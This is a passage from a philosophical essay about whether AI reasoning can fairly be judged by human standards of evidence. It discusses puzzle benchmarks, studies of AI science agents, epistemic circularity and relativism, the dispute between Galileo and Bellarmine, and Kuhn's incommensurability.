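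Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on moderately hard ones, and both failed on the hardest. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less reasoning, though they were well below their length limit. Even giving them a step-by-step procedure for Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

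Alex Lawsen blamed the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that he says the language model Claude Opus mostly wrote. His clearest point was that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and counted them as failures.

His other main argument concerned output limits. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and Lawsen estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes ten. A model limited to 64,000 tokens can write out the 4,095 moves for 12 disks but not the 8,191 for 13. However, Lawsen conceded that most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit. He suggested that they were choosing to stop early, since some had broken off after saying the list was getting too long. When he asked several models for a short program that solves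 the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. The models had probably seen this standard program in training, so they may have relied more on memory than on reasoning to write it.

Lawsen also showed that requiring a flawless list is harsh. A model that gets 99.99% of its tokens right would complete a 10,000-token answer without an error only about 37% of the time. But rare errors can't explain these results. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reported that the first mistake with eight disks came at around move 40. A model with 99.99% accuracy would get that far, about 400 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, without an error about 96% of the time.

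The revised version also dropped the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi cases with more than 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues kept their main conclusion because the models had already failed on smaller puzzles.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To shorten each answer, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, so output limits were not the whole explanation. In River Crossing, they used only solvable cases. The model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy, because with four seats two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, repeatedly.

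Each side was therefore partly right. The unsolvable cases were an error unrelated to human standards, since no solver could have passed them. The Tower of Hanoi results are good evidence that these models, all from 2025 or earlier, couldn't reliably carry out a long, simple procedure in writing. They are weaker evidence that the models couldn't reason, because many people who understand the puzzle would also make a mistake in 255 written moves. Comparing the models with an imaginary person who never makes mistakes would be anthropofabulation.

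### Judging results and judging process

A *result criterion* concerns what a reasoner produces, and a *process criterion* concerns how it produces it. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that result criteria often can't show whether a system has the ability its developers claim. He considers a test faulty if a system without the relevant mechanism can pass it, as the machine with the stored sums can. The judge must therefore say beforehand which mechanism the ability needs, and simply naming the human one is mechanistic chauvinism. For addition, the judge can avoid this by using numbers that are unlikely to be in any table, which exposes stored answers without requiring the machine to add as people do.

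Two studies from 2026 examined process more directly by looking at how AI *agents* do research. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as databases and simulators. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. They used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B), each with two kinds of *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying the metals in a solution by adding chemicals and watching what happens.

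The agents often did very well on the procedural tasks. But on the hardest versions of two of the hypothesis-driven tasks, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%. Ríos-García and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 mark where an agent stated a hypothesis, gathered evidence, tested a prediction or changed its mind in a sample of the agents' written reasoning.

| Pattern in the written reasoning | Share of records |
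|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief because evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| The agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

Better scaffolds are unlikely to fix this. In a statistical model predicting success, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the scaffold for only 1.5%. On the harder tasks, giving an agent the first steps of an earlier successful attempt helped only when those steps made up nearly the whole solution.

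The labels seem fairly reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned them and was also one of the models under study, but it agreed with human experts 95.7% of the time on 25 sample records. The percentages are harder to interpret. An agent may be influenced by evidence that it doesn't mention, just as a chemist may leave a thought out of a lab notebook. We would also need the same count for human scientists to know whether 68% is unusually high. Ríos-García and colleagues also claim that agents don't adapt their reasoning to the task, but the share of records with unused evidence was 82% in procedural tasks and 60% in hypothesis-driven ones.

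Some conclude that the way a non-human reasoner reaches its results can't justify them. That may be true, but an outside check can still justify them, so a poor reasoning process matters most when no such check is available.

### Research that its judges rejected

The other study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), looked at questions whose answers can't be checked simply. It took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was how far people can control the personas that language models take on, and the other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to write a paper on each. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference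 reviewers would.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environment and run hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. But they tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. One agent tried a few ways to detect changed data and, when they failed, concluded that no method of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

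These agents heeded contrary evidence, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden results to make a paper look better. But they gave weak evidence too much weight, which is almost the opposite of the failure that Ríos-García and colleagues found in the agents they studied.

The reviewers' complaints also combined different kinds of criteria. Both reviewers disliked the dense writing, and the two papers exceeded the conference's page limit. Standards for readability and length are human-scaled because they suit readers with limited time and patience. The objection to drawing a general conclusion from a few failures applies to any reasoner, and would be just as strong if the only readers were machines.

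Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their study. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The study covered only two papers, and some members of the team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A further run on the second question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems. Ordinary blind review would avoid some of these biases, but it is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

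### Human habits and general requirements

Scientists are supposed to test their hypotheses and take account of evidence against them. To see whether this is only a human habit, suppose that a flask contains metal A or metal B, with equal probability. A test turns the liquid blue 90% of the time if the metal is A and 30% of the time if it is B. A reasoner that ignores the test will be right half the time. One that answers "A" when the liquid turns blue and "B" otherwise will be right more often:

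0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8

This calculation doesn't depend on who is guessing. Unless logic and arithmetic are only human, any inquirer that wants the right answer and doesn't yet have it does better by using the evidence. If the liquid doesn't turn blue, there is still a 12.5% chance that the metal is A (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7)), so a careful inquirer might repeat the test before ruling A out.

Inquirers can differ much more in how they use evidence. People tend to pick one hypothesis, test it, and keep it or drop it. A machine could instead assign probabilities to thousands of hypotheses and adjust them all after each test, without stating or refuting any particular one. A judge who looked for refutations in its written reasoning would find few. A fairer method would be to change the test result, run the machine again, and see whether its conclusion changes as it should.

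In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) call for more criteria of this kind. They want philosophers and scientists to define aims such as understanding, curiosity and surprise in ways that apply to both biological and artificial scientists and that a computer can measure. Their model is the philosopher Henk de Regt's account, in which scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculations.

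Krenn and Champion say this definition doesn't depend on being human, but they found the part about exact calculations hard to apply to AI, perhaps because it is scaled to human abilities. Seeing roughly what a theory implies is impressive in people partly because exact calculation is slow for them, whereas the calculation may be easier for a computer than the rough judgement. They turned the definition into a test of whether a machine can teach what it has found, but they admit the test is impractical on a large scale.

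Making a criterion computable can also change what it measures. One measure of surprise that Krenn and Champion discuss is how much an observation changes a system's probabilities. This works for both people and machines, but they acknowledge that it leaves out the feeling of surprise. It also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, since a machine that abandons a true theory because of a faulty reading would score highly.

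### Whether machines can pass at all

Some critics think that language models can't meet any standard of warranted belief, however well they perform. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* describes a language model as taking a random walk through possible words, with each word drawn according to probabilities learned from text. On this view, the same process produces true and false sentences, and nothing in it is directed at truth. People's judgements are biased, but contact with the world, other people and institutions keeps correcting them.

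The last point is strong. Agents with tools do get corrections from the world, but the study by Ríos-García and colleagues suggests that they often fail to use them. The random-walk argument is weaker, because it covers only how a model picks a word from its probabilities, not how it calculates them. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments in which small networks of the same general type learned a method for a form of addition that also worked on new problems. These networks make the right answer more probable because they have calculated it. We can't tell from the random-walk description whether large models often do something similar, so that remains a question for research.

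Gilestro takes the opposite view, arguing that critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. He compares this with the treatment of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African poet in Boston. Printers didn't believe that she had written her poems, so in 1772 eighteen prominent citizens examined her and confirmed that she had. Even so, Thomas Jefferson later dismissed her work as imitation. Gilestro stresses that the moral situations aren't comparable. He objects to arguments in which no achievement could count as evidence of ability, and he wants falsifiable standards that apply equally to people and machines.

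But people can have good reasons to make a criterion stricter. Gilestro thinks critics unfairly dismiss a model's success by saying that it saw similar problems in training, since nobody discounts an expert's knowledge for having come from books. This is fair when the model can use what it learned on new problems, but sometimes researchers can test whether it just remembers the answers. Shojaee and colleagues noted that models did worse on a 2025 mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better in 2025. One likely explanation is that the models had already seen some of the 2024 problems.

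Judges can more easily tell a good reason from an excuse if they write down beforehand what they expect and what would change their minds. Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. The median estimate was a 30% chance that the agents would write a paper deserving at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections surprised few of them. But nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't fix. They were wrong, and because their predictions were on record, they couldn't easily say afterwards that the engineering had never been a real test.

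## Whether judging by our own standards begs the question

The calculation about the metal in the flask holds for any inquirer, but people can check it only with human reasoning. A critic could therefore accuse them of *begging the question*, which means assuming what they are supposed to prove. A critic could also accuse anyone who judges a machine's progress by human standards of evidence of doing this.

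### Three kinds of circle

The crudest way to argue in a circle is to use the conclusion as a premise: "My memory is reliable and today is Tuesday, so my memory is reliable." The conclusion follows, but someone with a terrible memory could make the same argument.

An argument can also be circular in a subtler way, by using the rule it is meant to support. For example, someone might argue that people have often predicted the future from the past and have usually been right, so they will probably be right in future too. This argument is *rule-circular* because the step from its premises to its conclusion treats the past as a guide to the future, even though no premise states that rule.

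*Epistemic circularity* is defending the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that same source. William Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) illustrates it with an argument about the senses. A bird-watcher forms beliefs based on what she sees, such as that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window or a tree in front of her. If 97% of a large and varied sample of such beliefs turn out to be true, she can conclude that sense perception is reliable. Philosophers call this a *track-record argument*.

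None of her premises states that perception is reliable. But somebody had to find out that the goldfinch was there, and the obvious way is to look. A camera doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone has to look at the photograph. The same problem affects less direct arguments, such as that perception helps people make successful predictions, or that different observers usually agree about what they perceive. People learn that a prediction came true by looking, and that others agree by listening to them.

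Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from the source itself. He thought perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are probably all basic, though he didn't claim to have proved it.

A person can judge a weather program by its forecasts without arguing in a circle, since nobody has to trust the program to read a rain gauge. The argument becomes circular when a critic asks why anyone should trust the person's eyes, or generalise from past forecasts to future ones, because any answer will rely on more observation and generalising.

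### The argument for relativism

That critic can use this circularity to argue for *epistemic relativism*, the view that evidence justifies a belief only relative to some epistemic system. An *epistemic system* is a set of principles about which evidence justifies which beliefs. One such principle is that people have some justification for believing that something is the way it looks to them in normal conditions.

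In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), the philosopher Paul Boghossian, a critic of relativism, reconstructed the argument to refute it. Martin Kusch, who is more sympathetic to relativism, restates Boghossian's version in six steps in *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*. These steps also apply to a person judging a machine.

| Step | The general argument | The same step for a person judging a machine |
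|---|---|---|
| 1 | We meet a system that differs from ours in a fundamental principle, one that doesn't derive from other principles. | The machine treats evidence according to a fundamental principle that people don't accept. |
| 2 | We owe a justification for keeping our system instead of switching. | The person owes a reason for using human principles instead of the machine's. |
| 3 | We can only use our own system to give one. | The person can only use human principles to give one. |
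| 4 | Nobody can justify a rule by using that same rule. | The person's reason therefore counts for nothing. |
| 5 | We have no justified belief about how our system compares with the other. | The person can't justifiably say that the machine reasons better or worse than people. |
| 6 | If there were absolute facts about justification, we could form justified beliefs about them, so there are none. | There is no fact about which of them reasons better, only a verdict relative to each system. |

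The final step assumes that if one system is better than another, people could find that out. Boghossian grants this because he sees little interest in facts about justification that nobody could ever know. Someone who rejects the assumption can say that a machine may have made progress that no person can recognise. That avoids relativism, but it doesn't help a hospital deciding whether to use the machine.

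### Could a machine reason by different principles?

The German logician Gottlob Frege discussed beings whose laws of thought contradict ours in the foreword to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893). He was attacking logicians who treated the laws of logic as descriptions of how people happen to think, and who would therefore have to accept that one set of laws holds for the beings and another for us. Frege would call the beings' thinking a previously unknown kind of madness. He thought that logic concerns what is true, whatever anyone believes, so beings who deny that every object is identical with itself are wrong.

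Frege admitted that logic can't prove its own most basic laws. He thought we can imagine beings who reject such a law, but we can't suppose that they are right to do so. A relativist will reply that we should expect anyone using our logic to say this. Frege has shown what we are bound to say about these beings, and they might be bound to say the same about us.

Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that nobody could have good reason to think such a complete conflict exists. To work out what speakers mean, an interpreter has to make assumptions about what they believe. Suppose two people watch a ketch sail past and one of them admires the "yawl". (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place.) If the speaker has good eyesight and a clear view, the listener will probably conclude that he calls ketches "yawls", not that he misperceived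 the boat.

Interpreters always have to rely on their own standards. Davidson argued that if they took most of what someone said to be false or unreasonable, they would have no grounds for their translation, or even for thinking that the sounds were speech. Applied to a machine, his argument means that people can't recognise its outputs as reasoning while finding all of it wrong. For example, they can treat a list of numbers as a weather forecast only if they can match most of the numbers with places, times and temperatures that make sense.

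Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that reality may extend beyond what we can think about. He imagined people whose minds never develop past the level of a nine-year-old's. They could talk and learn a good deal about the world, but they could never understand Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. If one of them argued, as Davidson does, that it makes no sense to speak of truths they couldn't understand, he would be wrong. Nagel saw no reason why other beings couldn't understand things that we can't, just as we understand things that these people can't.

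The physicist David Wolpert raised a similar possibility in *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?* (2022). A single-celled organism such as a paramecium can't form the idea of a question, let alone ask one about physics. Human mathematics and science always consist of finite strings of symbols. Wolpert asked whether this reflects a feature of reality or only the limits of human minds.

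Nagel and Wolpert make it plausible that a machine could have concepts no human can grasp. But reasoners with different concepts can share the same principles of evidence. Nagel's nine-year-olds don't understand Maxwell's equations, but they can hear whether a radio built using those equations works. If it stays silent, they and the physicists will agree that something has gone wrong.

Davidson's argument, however, doesn't rule out a difference in one or two fundamental principles, because it requires agreement only on most things. Kusch gives a human example in *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism*. Some people accept that if it seems to them that God is telling them something, they have some justification for believing that he is. Alston defended this principle in a book, arguing that it has no non-circular support but that neither does the principle of trusting the senses. Many philosophers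 who reject Alston's principle presumably agree with him about nearly everything else.

Markus Seidel objects that trusting the senses and trusting religious experience are both instances of a broader principle about perception, so the two systems are not fundamentally different. The broader principle might be that if something seems true to you, you have some justification for believing it. Kusch answers that people can share a principle this general and still disagree so deeply that changing sides would feel like a revolution in thought. A machine could likewise be mostly interpretable but count as evidence something that people think is irrelevant. So the argument's first step describes a real possibility, though a less extreme one than Frege's.

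### Do we owe a justification?

Boghossian thinks people have a *blind entitlement* to use the epistemic system they find themselves with, without first proving that it is correct. They need to defend it only if they meet a coherent rival whose record is impressive enough to make them doubt their own. Imaginary aliens who reject basic logic don't create this need, because they have no record.

The sociologist David Bloor, whose relativism Kusch defends, answers that supporters of any other system could claim the same entitlement. Wim Vanrie and Maarten Van Dyck make a related criticism in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo* (2021). They agree that everyone may start from the system they have, but deny that this puts anyone in a position to show that the system is absolutely correct. These are good objections to Boghossian, who wanted to defend absolute facts about justification. But a person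 judging a machine only needs to be reasonable in using human standards, and doesn't have to show that no other standards could be as good.

AlphaFold has an impressive record of predicting protein structures, but people could establish that record only by using observation, arithmetic and generalisation from a sample. The record may give biologists a reason to doubt some human habits, such as trusting only predictions whose derivation they can follow. It can't easily give them a reason to doubt observation itself, because they would then lose their evidence that AlphaFold did well.

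People can therefore use some parts of their system to correct others. MacFarlane, in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, points out that epistemic principles leave a great deal open. One principle lets people generalise once they have seen enough cases, but how many are enough depends on what they already know. A chemist might measure the melting point of a pure substance once or twice, whereas a doctor testing a drug may need thousands of patients. Principles can also conflict, as when something looks unlike anything seen before, and people then have to decide which to trust. Although we can defend our system only by using it, we can also change it in this way.

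### Can a circular defence justify anything?

The argument for relativism depends heavily on the claim that a circular defence justifies nothing. Alston thought this was false for epistemic circularity, because a person can be justified in a belief without having justified it by argument. Suppose perceptual beliefs are justified if they arise from experience in the normal way and the person has no strong reason to doubt them. The bird-watcher is then justified in believing that a goldfinch is at the window, even if she has never considered whether perception is reliable. She can use that belief, along with many others, as evidence that perception is reliable.

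One could insist that she must first be justified in thinking that perception is reliable. Alston replies that this demand would never end. If experience isn't enough without a justified belief that experience is reliable, then experience and that belief together shouldn't be enough either. She would need a further justified belief that the combination is reliable, then another, and so on. The demand has to stop somewhere, and Alston sees no reason not to stop at the beginning and accept that experience is enough without the further belief.

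Alston accepted that such arguments can't persuade people who really doubt their senses, because those people won't accept the premises. He also accepted that no one can achieve what he called *full reflective justification*, which means supporting a belief with an argument, supporting every premise of that argument with another, and continuing until nothing remains unsupported. Anyone who tries will soon have to use the original conclusion as a premise. He compared this to tying things down with rope. We can support any particular belief but not everything that supports it, just as we can tie down an object but not every rope that holds it.

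A more serious problem is that people can defend bad sources in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes Alston's later complaint that if crystal-ball gazing were reliable, its track record could show that it was. People who ask whether a source is reliable want to tell good sources from bad ones, and this kind of argument doesn't help them.

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gives the example of Roxanne, whose car has a reliable fuel gauge, though she doesn't know it is reliable. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and so believes that the tank is full. She does this with many different readings, notes that the gauge has been right every time, and concludes that it is reliable. Some theories imply that she now knows this, since every step she took was reliable. Most people think she has learned nothing about the gauge.

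Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, describe a disagreement between Susan and Sally. Susan trusts her senses in the usual way. When Sally seems to see a lake, she believes there is no lake and that she is living in a simulation like the one in *The Matrix*. She still acts as if the lake were there, so she gets by. Susan defends her way of forming beliefs with a track-record argument, but then realises that Sally could do the same. This troubles Susan so much that she stops believing her senses are reliable.

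Lynch and Silva don't think anyone could blame Susan for losing confidence in her senses. But if Alston is right, her argument still justifies trusting them, and she can justifiably believe that it does. She would then be blameless in refusing to believe something she thinks she has good reason to believe, which seems like hypocrisy. Lynch and Silva take this as a reason to doubt that circular arguments can justify their conclusions in such disagreements. A defender of Alston could reply that Susan is wrong to lose confidence, because she has learned nothing new about her senses and could have thought of Sally's strange method herself.

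Circular tests also differ in whether they can fail. Roxanne's test can't, because she compares the gauge with beliefs she got from it. If the gauge had been stuck on "full", she would still have found it accurate every time. But people can use perception to discover that perception has gone wrong. A stick half under water looks bent but feels straight. MacFarlane mentions research on change blindness, in which psychologists had to rely on their own eyesight to discover that people can miss surprisingly large changes in what they are looking at.

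When a source passes a test it could have failed, that is some evidence in its favour. Suppose someone asks a source ten yes-or-no questions, then asks them again in different words. A reliable source gives matching answers 95% of the time, and a guessing source does so half the time. The probability that all ten pairs match is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, for the reliable source, and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, for the guessing one. Ten matches therefore favour reliability over guessing by about 600 to 1.

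But a source that always makes the same mistake could match just as often as the reliable one, so the ten matches are no evidence against that kind of error. Sally's beliefs about lakes would pass easily. Such tests can still expose some bad sources, so the claim that a circular defence justifies nothing is too strong. But they can't show which of two internally consistent sources is right when the two disagree.

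### Bellarmine and Galileo

The best-known example of such a conflict is Galileo's dispute with Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, the most important theologian in Rome, about whether the Earth moves around the Sun. Galileo published his first telescope discoveries in 1610. In 1616 the Roman Inquisition declared it heretical to say that the Sun stands still at the centre of the world, and Church censors suspended Copernicus's book days later.

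Relativists have described the dispute between Galileo and Bellarmine as a clash between two epistemic systems. As Boghossian reconstructs their view, Galileo relied on observation, while Bellarmine also accepted the Bible as a source of evidence about the heavens, and neither could defend his principles without using them. Boghossian replies that Bellarmine used his eyes to see that the Sun was shining, so he had no good reason to reject observation about the arrangement of the planets. If he did reject it, his system was incoherent. If he trusted the Bible because of ordinary evidence that it was the word of God, he had the same system as Galileo but reached a different conclusion.

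Boghossian gets some of the history wrong. He repeats a story that Bellarmine refused to look through the telescope, but Vanrie and Van Dyck point out that Bellarmine did look and also consulted the astronomers at the Jesuit college in Rome. He didn't dispute what Galileo had seen. Bellarmine also had a reason for treating the heavens differently, since the leading physics of the time, as Kusch explains, held that the heavens and the Earth obeyed different laws.

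Galileo accepted that the Bible was the word of God. Kusch shows that the two men mostly agreed on what to do when a claim about nature seemed to contradict the Bible.

| The claim about nature | Galileo | Bellarmine |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has demonstrated it | Reinterpret the Bible | Reinterpret the Bible |
| Someone could demonstrate it, but nobody has yet | Leave the question open | Follow the literal reading of the Bible |
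| Nobody could ever demonstrate it | Follow the Bible | Follow the Bible |

Galileo put the motion of the Earth in the middle row. Bellarmine probably put it in the bottom one, but he would have rejected it in either case.

Vanrie and Van Dyck conclude that the two men shared their fundamental principles and disagreed about how to weigh them in a situation nobody had foreseen. The telescope showed that Venus has a full cycle of phases, like the Moon, which indicated that it circles the Sun. This was a serious problem for Ptolemy's ancient model, in which all the planets circle the Earth. But the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth, and his model predicted the same phases.

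Galileo trusted that his telescope would lead to further discoveries that would settle the matter, although no research programme of that kind had ever done so. Bellarmine took a rule about following the Church Fathers in matters of faith and applied it to everything in the Bible, which the Church had not explicitly done before. Vanrie and Van Dyck think both steps were bold but reasonable. Galileo accused his opponents of begging the question by using the Bible against astronomy when astronomy had already cast doubt on their reading of the Bible. Vanrie and Van Dyck observe that Bellarmine could have made the reverse accusation against Galileo.

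MacFarlane suggests describing the dispute in terms of probability. Bellarmine was much more confident of the literal reading than Galileo was, so he needed stronger evidence to give it up. Suppose Galileo starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that the Earth moves, while Bellarmine thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance. They then get evidence that is 20 times as likely if the Earth moves as if it doesn't. Galileo should now be about 95% confident that it moves, but Bellarmine only about 2%. After two more independent pieces of evidence this strong, Bellarmine should be about 89% confident, so the two men would gradually come to agree.

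Vanrie and Van Dyck think that Bellarmine saw no evidence at all for a moving Earth in what the telescope had shown, and that Galileo saw none for a stationary Earth in the Bible, so the dispute wasn't really about how much evidence there was. The phases of Venus partly support Bellarmine's view. They were just as likely on Tycho's model, in which the Earth is stationary, as on Copernicus's, so no number of observations of them could favour one model over the other.

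Vanrie and Van Dyck argue persuasively that both approaches were rational in 1615, when Galileo could not demonstrate that the Earth moves. But a demonstration might still have settled the dispute, because Bellarmine accepted that a real one would require a new reading of the Bible. In 1838 the astronomer Friedrich Bessel measured a tiny yearly shift in the position of a star, which is what we should expect to see from a moving Earth. Vanrie and Van Dyck argue that relying on later astronomy would still be circular from Bellarmine's point of view, and he might have denied that Bessel's measurement was a demonstration. But he would have had to explain why, using a standard that he and Galileo shared.

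### The Galilean strategy

Bellarmine could accept Galileo's observations because people had found ways to check the telescope. In *Real Realism* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls the method the *Galilean strategy*. People first test an instrument where they can check the results with their own eyes. If it does well, they trust it on things they can't see without it, unless they have a specific reason to think it works differently there. In 1609, for example, Galileo took Venetian officials up a bell tower and showed them ships that were too far away to see with the naked eye. The officials could confirm what they had seen by waiting for the ships to come closer.

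This doesn't beg the question in favour of the telescope, because the officials used only their eyes to check it. But they still had to assume that what worked for ships would work for planets. Martin Horky, who attended one of Galileo's demonstrations in Bologna in 1610, reported that the telescope worked wonderfully on earth but was deceptive in the sky, where some stars appeared double. People who believed the heavens obeyed different laws had another reason for doubt.

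Galileo's supporters could answer by checking the telescope on objects in the sky that were also visible without it. In the Pleiades, a cluster of stars, the telescope showed the few stars that everyone knew, along with dozens that nobody had seen before. If it showed the familiar stars accurately, that was a reason to believe the others were real.

People can use the same strategy with a machine. AlphaFold did well on proteins whose structures experimenters had measured, which is a reason to trust its predictions for similar proteins that nobody has measured. That reason is weaker for proteins unlike any in the tests or the training data. Unlike a telescope, a machine may also have learned from the kinds of question that people can check. It could then be much better at those than at the questions people most need it to answer.

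Even a perfect check of this sort shows only that an instrument is accurate. Bellarmine accepted that the telescope was accurate about Venus but still disagreed with Galileo about what this implied. Two scientists who trust the same machine could likewise disagree about what its predictions are evidence for.

### Who can complain of begging the question?

Whether an argument begs the question depends partly on whom it is meant to convince. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes showing that something is true from showing it to a particular audience. The first requires a good argument with justified premises, and the second also requires the audience to accept those premises. A track-record argument for perception might show that perception is reliable but fail to convince anyone who doubts it.

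Suppose two doctors disagree about whether the new version of a diagnostic system is better than the old one. Both accept that a biopsy can show whether a tumour is malignant, so neither begs the question by citing biopsies. A philosopher who doubts all observation won't be convinced, but they would have to doubt the old version's results too.

If a third doctor trusted the machine more than the biopsies, citing biopsies would beg the question against her. Lynch and Silva think this kind of failure matters beyond winning arguments, because people who must make decisions together should be able to give one another reasons that each can recognise as reasons. The doctors can look for other evidence that all three accept, such as which patients later become ill.

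The machine isn't normally a party to the dispute over standards. Checking a thermometer doesn't beg the question against it, because a thermometer doesn't defend any standard of accuracy. A more advanced machine might produce arguments for judging it by different standards. Its judges should then consider those arguments, and some may be good. But the judges can only assess them by the standards they already have, as they would if the arguments came from a person.

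Judging a machine by its own standards would also be circular. Suppose a machine rates its new version above its old one, and its users accept this because the rating follows the machine's own principles. They are then like Roxanne, who relied on her fuel gauge's own readings to conclude that it was accurate. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared this sort of procedure to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. If the users instead accept the rating because the machine has been right in the past, they have judged its record by human standards. Using another AI model as the judge raises the same question about that model.

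Bloor's point that every side can use circular arguments therefore also applies to the machine. If circularity were reason enough to reject human standards, it would also be reason enough to reject the machine's, so it gives nobody a reason to switch. People also cannot always avoid the problem by refusing to judge, as Susan did. A hospital that suspends judgement about whether a new diagnostic system is better still has to choose a way to diagnose its patients.

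## Why rival paradigms are hard to compare

Galileo and Bellarmine disagreed about how much weight to give the Bible. Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that people who rely only on scientific evidence can have a similar disagreement. If both sides in a scientific revolution agreed on which problems to solve, what counts as a solution and what the facts are, they could more or less settle the dispute by counting the problems each paradigm solves. Kuhn thought they never completely agree on all three, so they always talk slightly past each other.

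Kuhn called this condition *incommensurability*, the lack of a common measure. The word comes from geometry. No unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal, yet we can still compare them and find that the diagonal is about 1.41 times as long. Kuhn likewise repeatedly denied that incommensurability makes theories impossible to compare, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* explains. In his account, rival scientists can lack a common measure in what their words mean, what they observe and which standards they apply.

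### Meaning

Some people called Copernicus mad for saying that the Earth moves. Kuhn thought they were not simply wrong, because staying in one place was part of what they meant by "earth". People who laughed at Einstein's idea of curved space were in a similar position, because until then "space" had meant something flat that matter couldn't affect.

Kuhn first met the problem as a physics student in the 1940s, when passages in Aristotle seemed absurd to him. They made sense once he realised that the Greek word usually translated as "motion" also covered growth and other kinds of change.

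He later traced the difficulty to how theories sort things into kinds. Within one theory, he argued, two kinds can't share members unless one contains the other. For example, nothing is both a dog and a cat, but every dog is an animal. Ptolemy's astronomy counts the Sun as a planet but not the Earth, and Copernicus's does the reverse. The claim that planets go round the Sun therefore makes no sense in Ptolemy's vocabulary. An astronomer has to replace Ptolemy's kind "planet" with Copernicus's and can't keep both, because both include Mars but neither contains the other.

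Kuhn later concluded that a historian must become bilingual, learning the older language instead of translating it. He now held that translation fails only for small groups of connected terms. That fits Davidson's argument that people can't recognise something as speech if they find nearly all of it unreasonable. Followers of Ptolemy and Copernicus, for example, could still agree about which light in the sky was Mars and where it would be next month.

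### Observation

Kuhn's most controversial claim was that supporters of rival paradigms work in different worlds. A follower of Aristotle who watched a weight swinging on a string saw a body falling slowly because the string held it back. A later physicist saw a pendulum repeating the same motion. The Aristotelian might measure how long the weight took to come to rest, and the physicist how long each swing took. Kuhn admitted that he couldn't explain the phrase "different worlds" any further, and he also said that both observers are looking at the same thing.

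Dalton's atomic theory implied that one of copper's two oxides should contain exactly twice as much oxygen as the other for a given weight of copper. Kuhn notes that the French chemist Joseph Proust, a fine experimenter whose view of compounds was close to Dalton's, measured a ratio of 1.47 to 1. Chemists accepted the theory anyway and spent almost another generation making their results fit it. By the end, Kuhn wrote, "the data themselves had changed", including the percentage composition of well-known compounds.

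Some of the published figures were wrong, which is a good reason to think that nobody could have settled the question by comparing Dalton's theory with them. It is a weaker reason to think that the chemists' world had changed, because they could use the theory to decide which results to doubt, but not to make a balance give the reading they wanted.

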